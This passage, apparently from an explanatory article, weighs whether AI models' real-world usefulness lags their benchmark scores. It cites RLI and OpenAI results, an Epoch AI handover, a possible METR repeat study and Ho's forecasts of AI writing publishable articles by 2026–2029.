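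The other interpretation is that usefulness improves too, but later than the scores. The RLI record rose more than sixfold in about eight months, OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven, and Epoch AI handed over to AI a task that it had recently used as a test. A delay would be natural because, as the table of 20 requirements shows, models can improve a great deal before much of their work becomes acceptable.

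For clearly specified tasks, the evidence favours the view that performance on real work follows test scores after a delay. For work that depends on judgement, there are too few repeated measurements to tell whether this is true or whether the tests overstate usefulness. Running each new model on the same set of real tasks, with the same harness and budget, would help most to settle the question. If the delay explains the gap, scores on these tasks, including those that are hard to check, should follow the test scores upward within a year or two. If the tests overstate usefulness, models will master one test after another while people spend as much time as before correcting the models' work. METR could also repeat its randomised pilot on a task with no simple measure of success, such as designing an experiment.

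In February, Ho gave AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. He gave it a 10% chance of moving a finished article, including footnotes, onto two websites by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. He would count a task as done only if he wanted to use the result.
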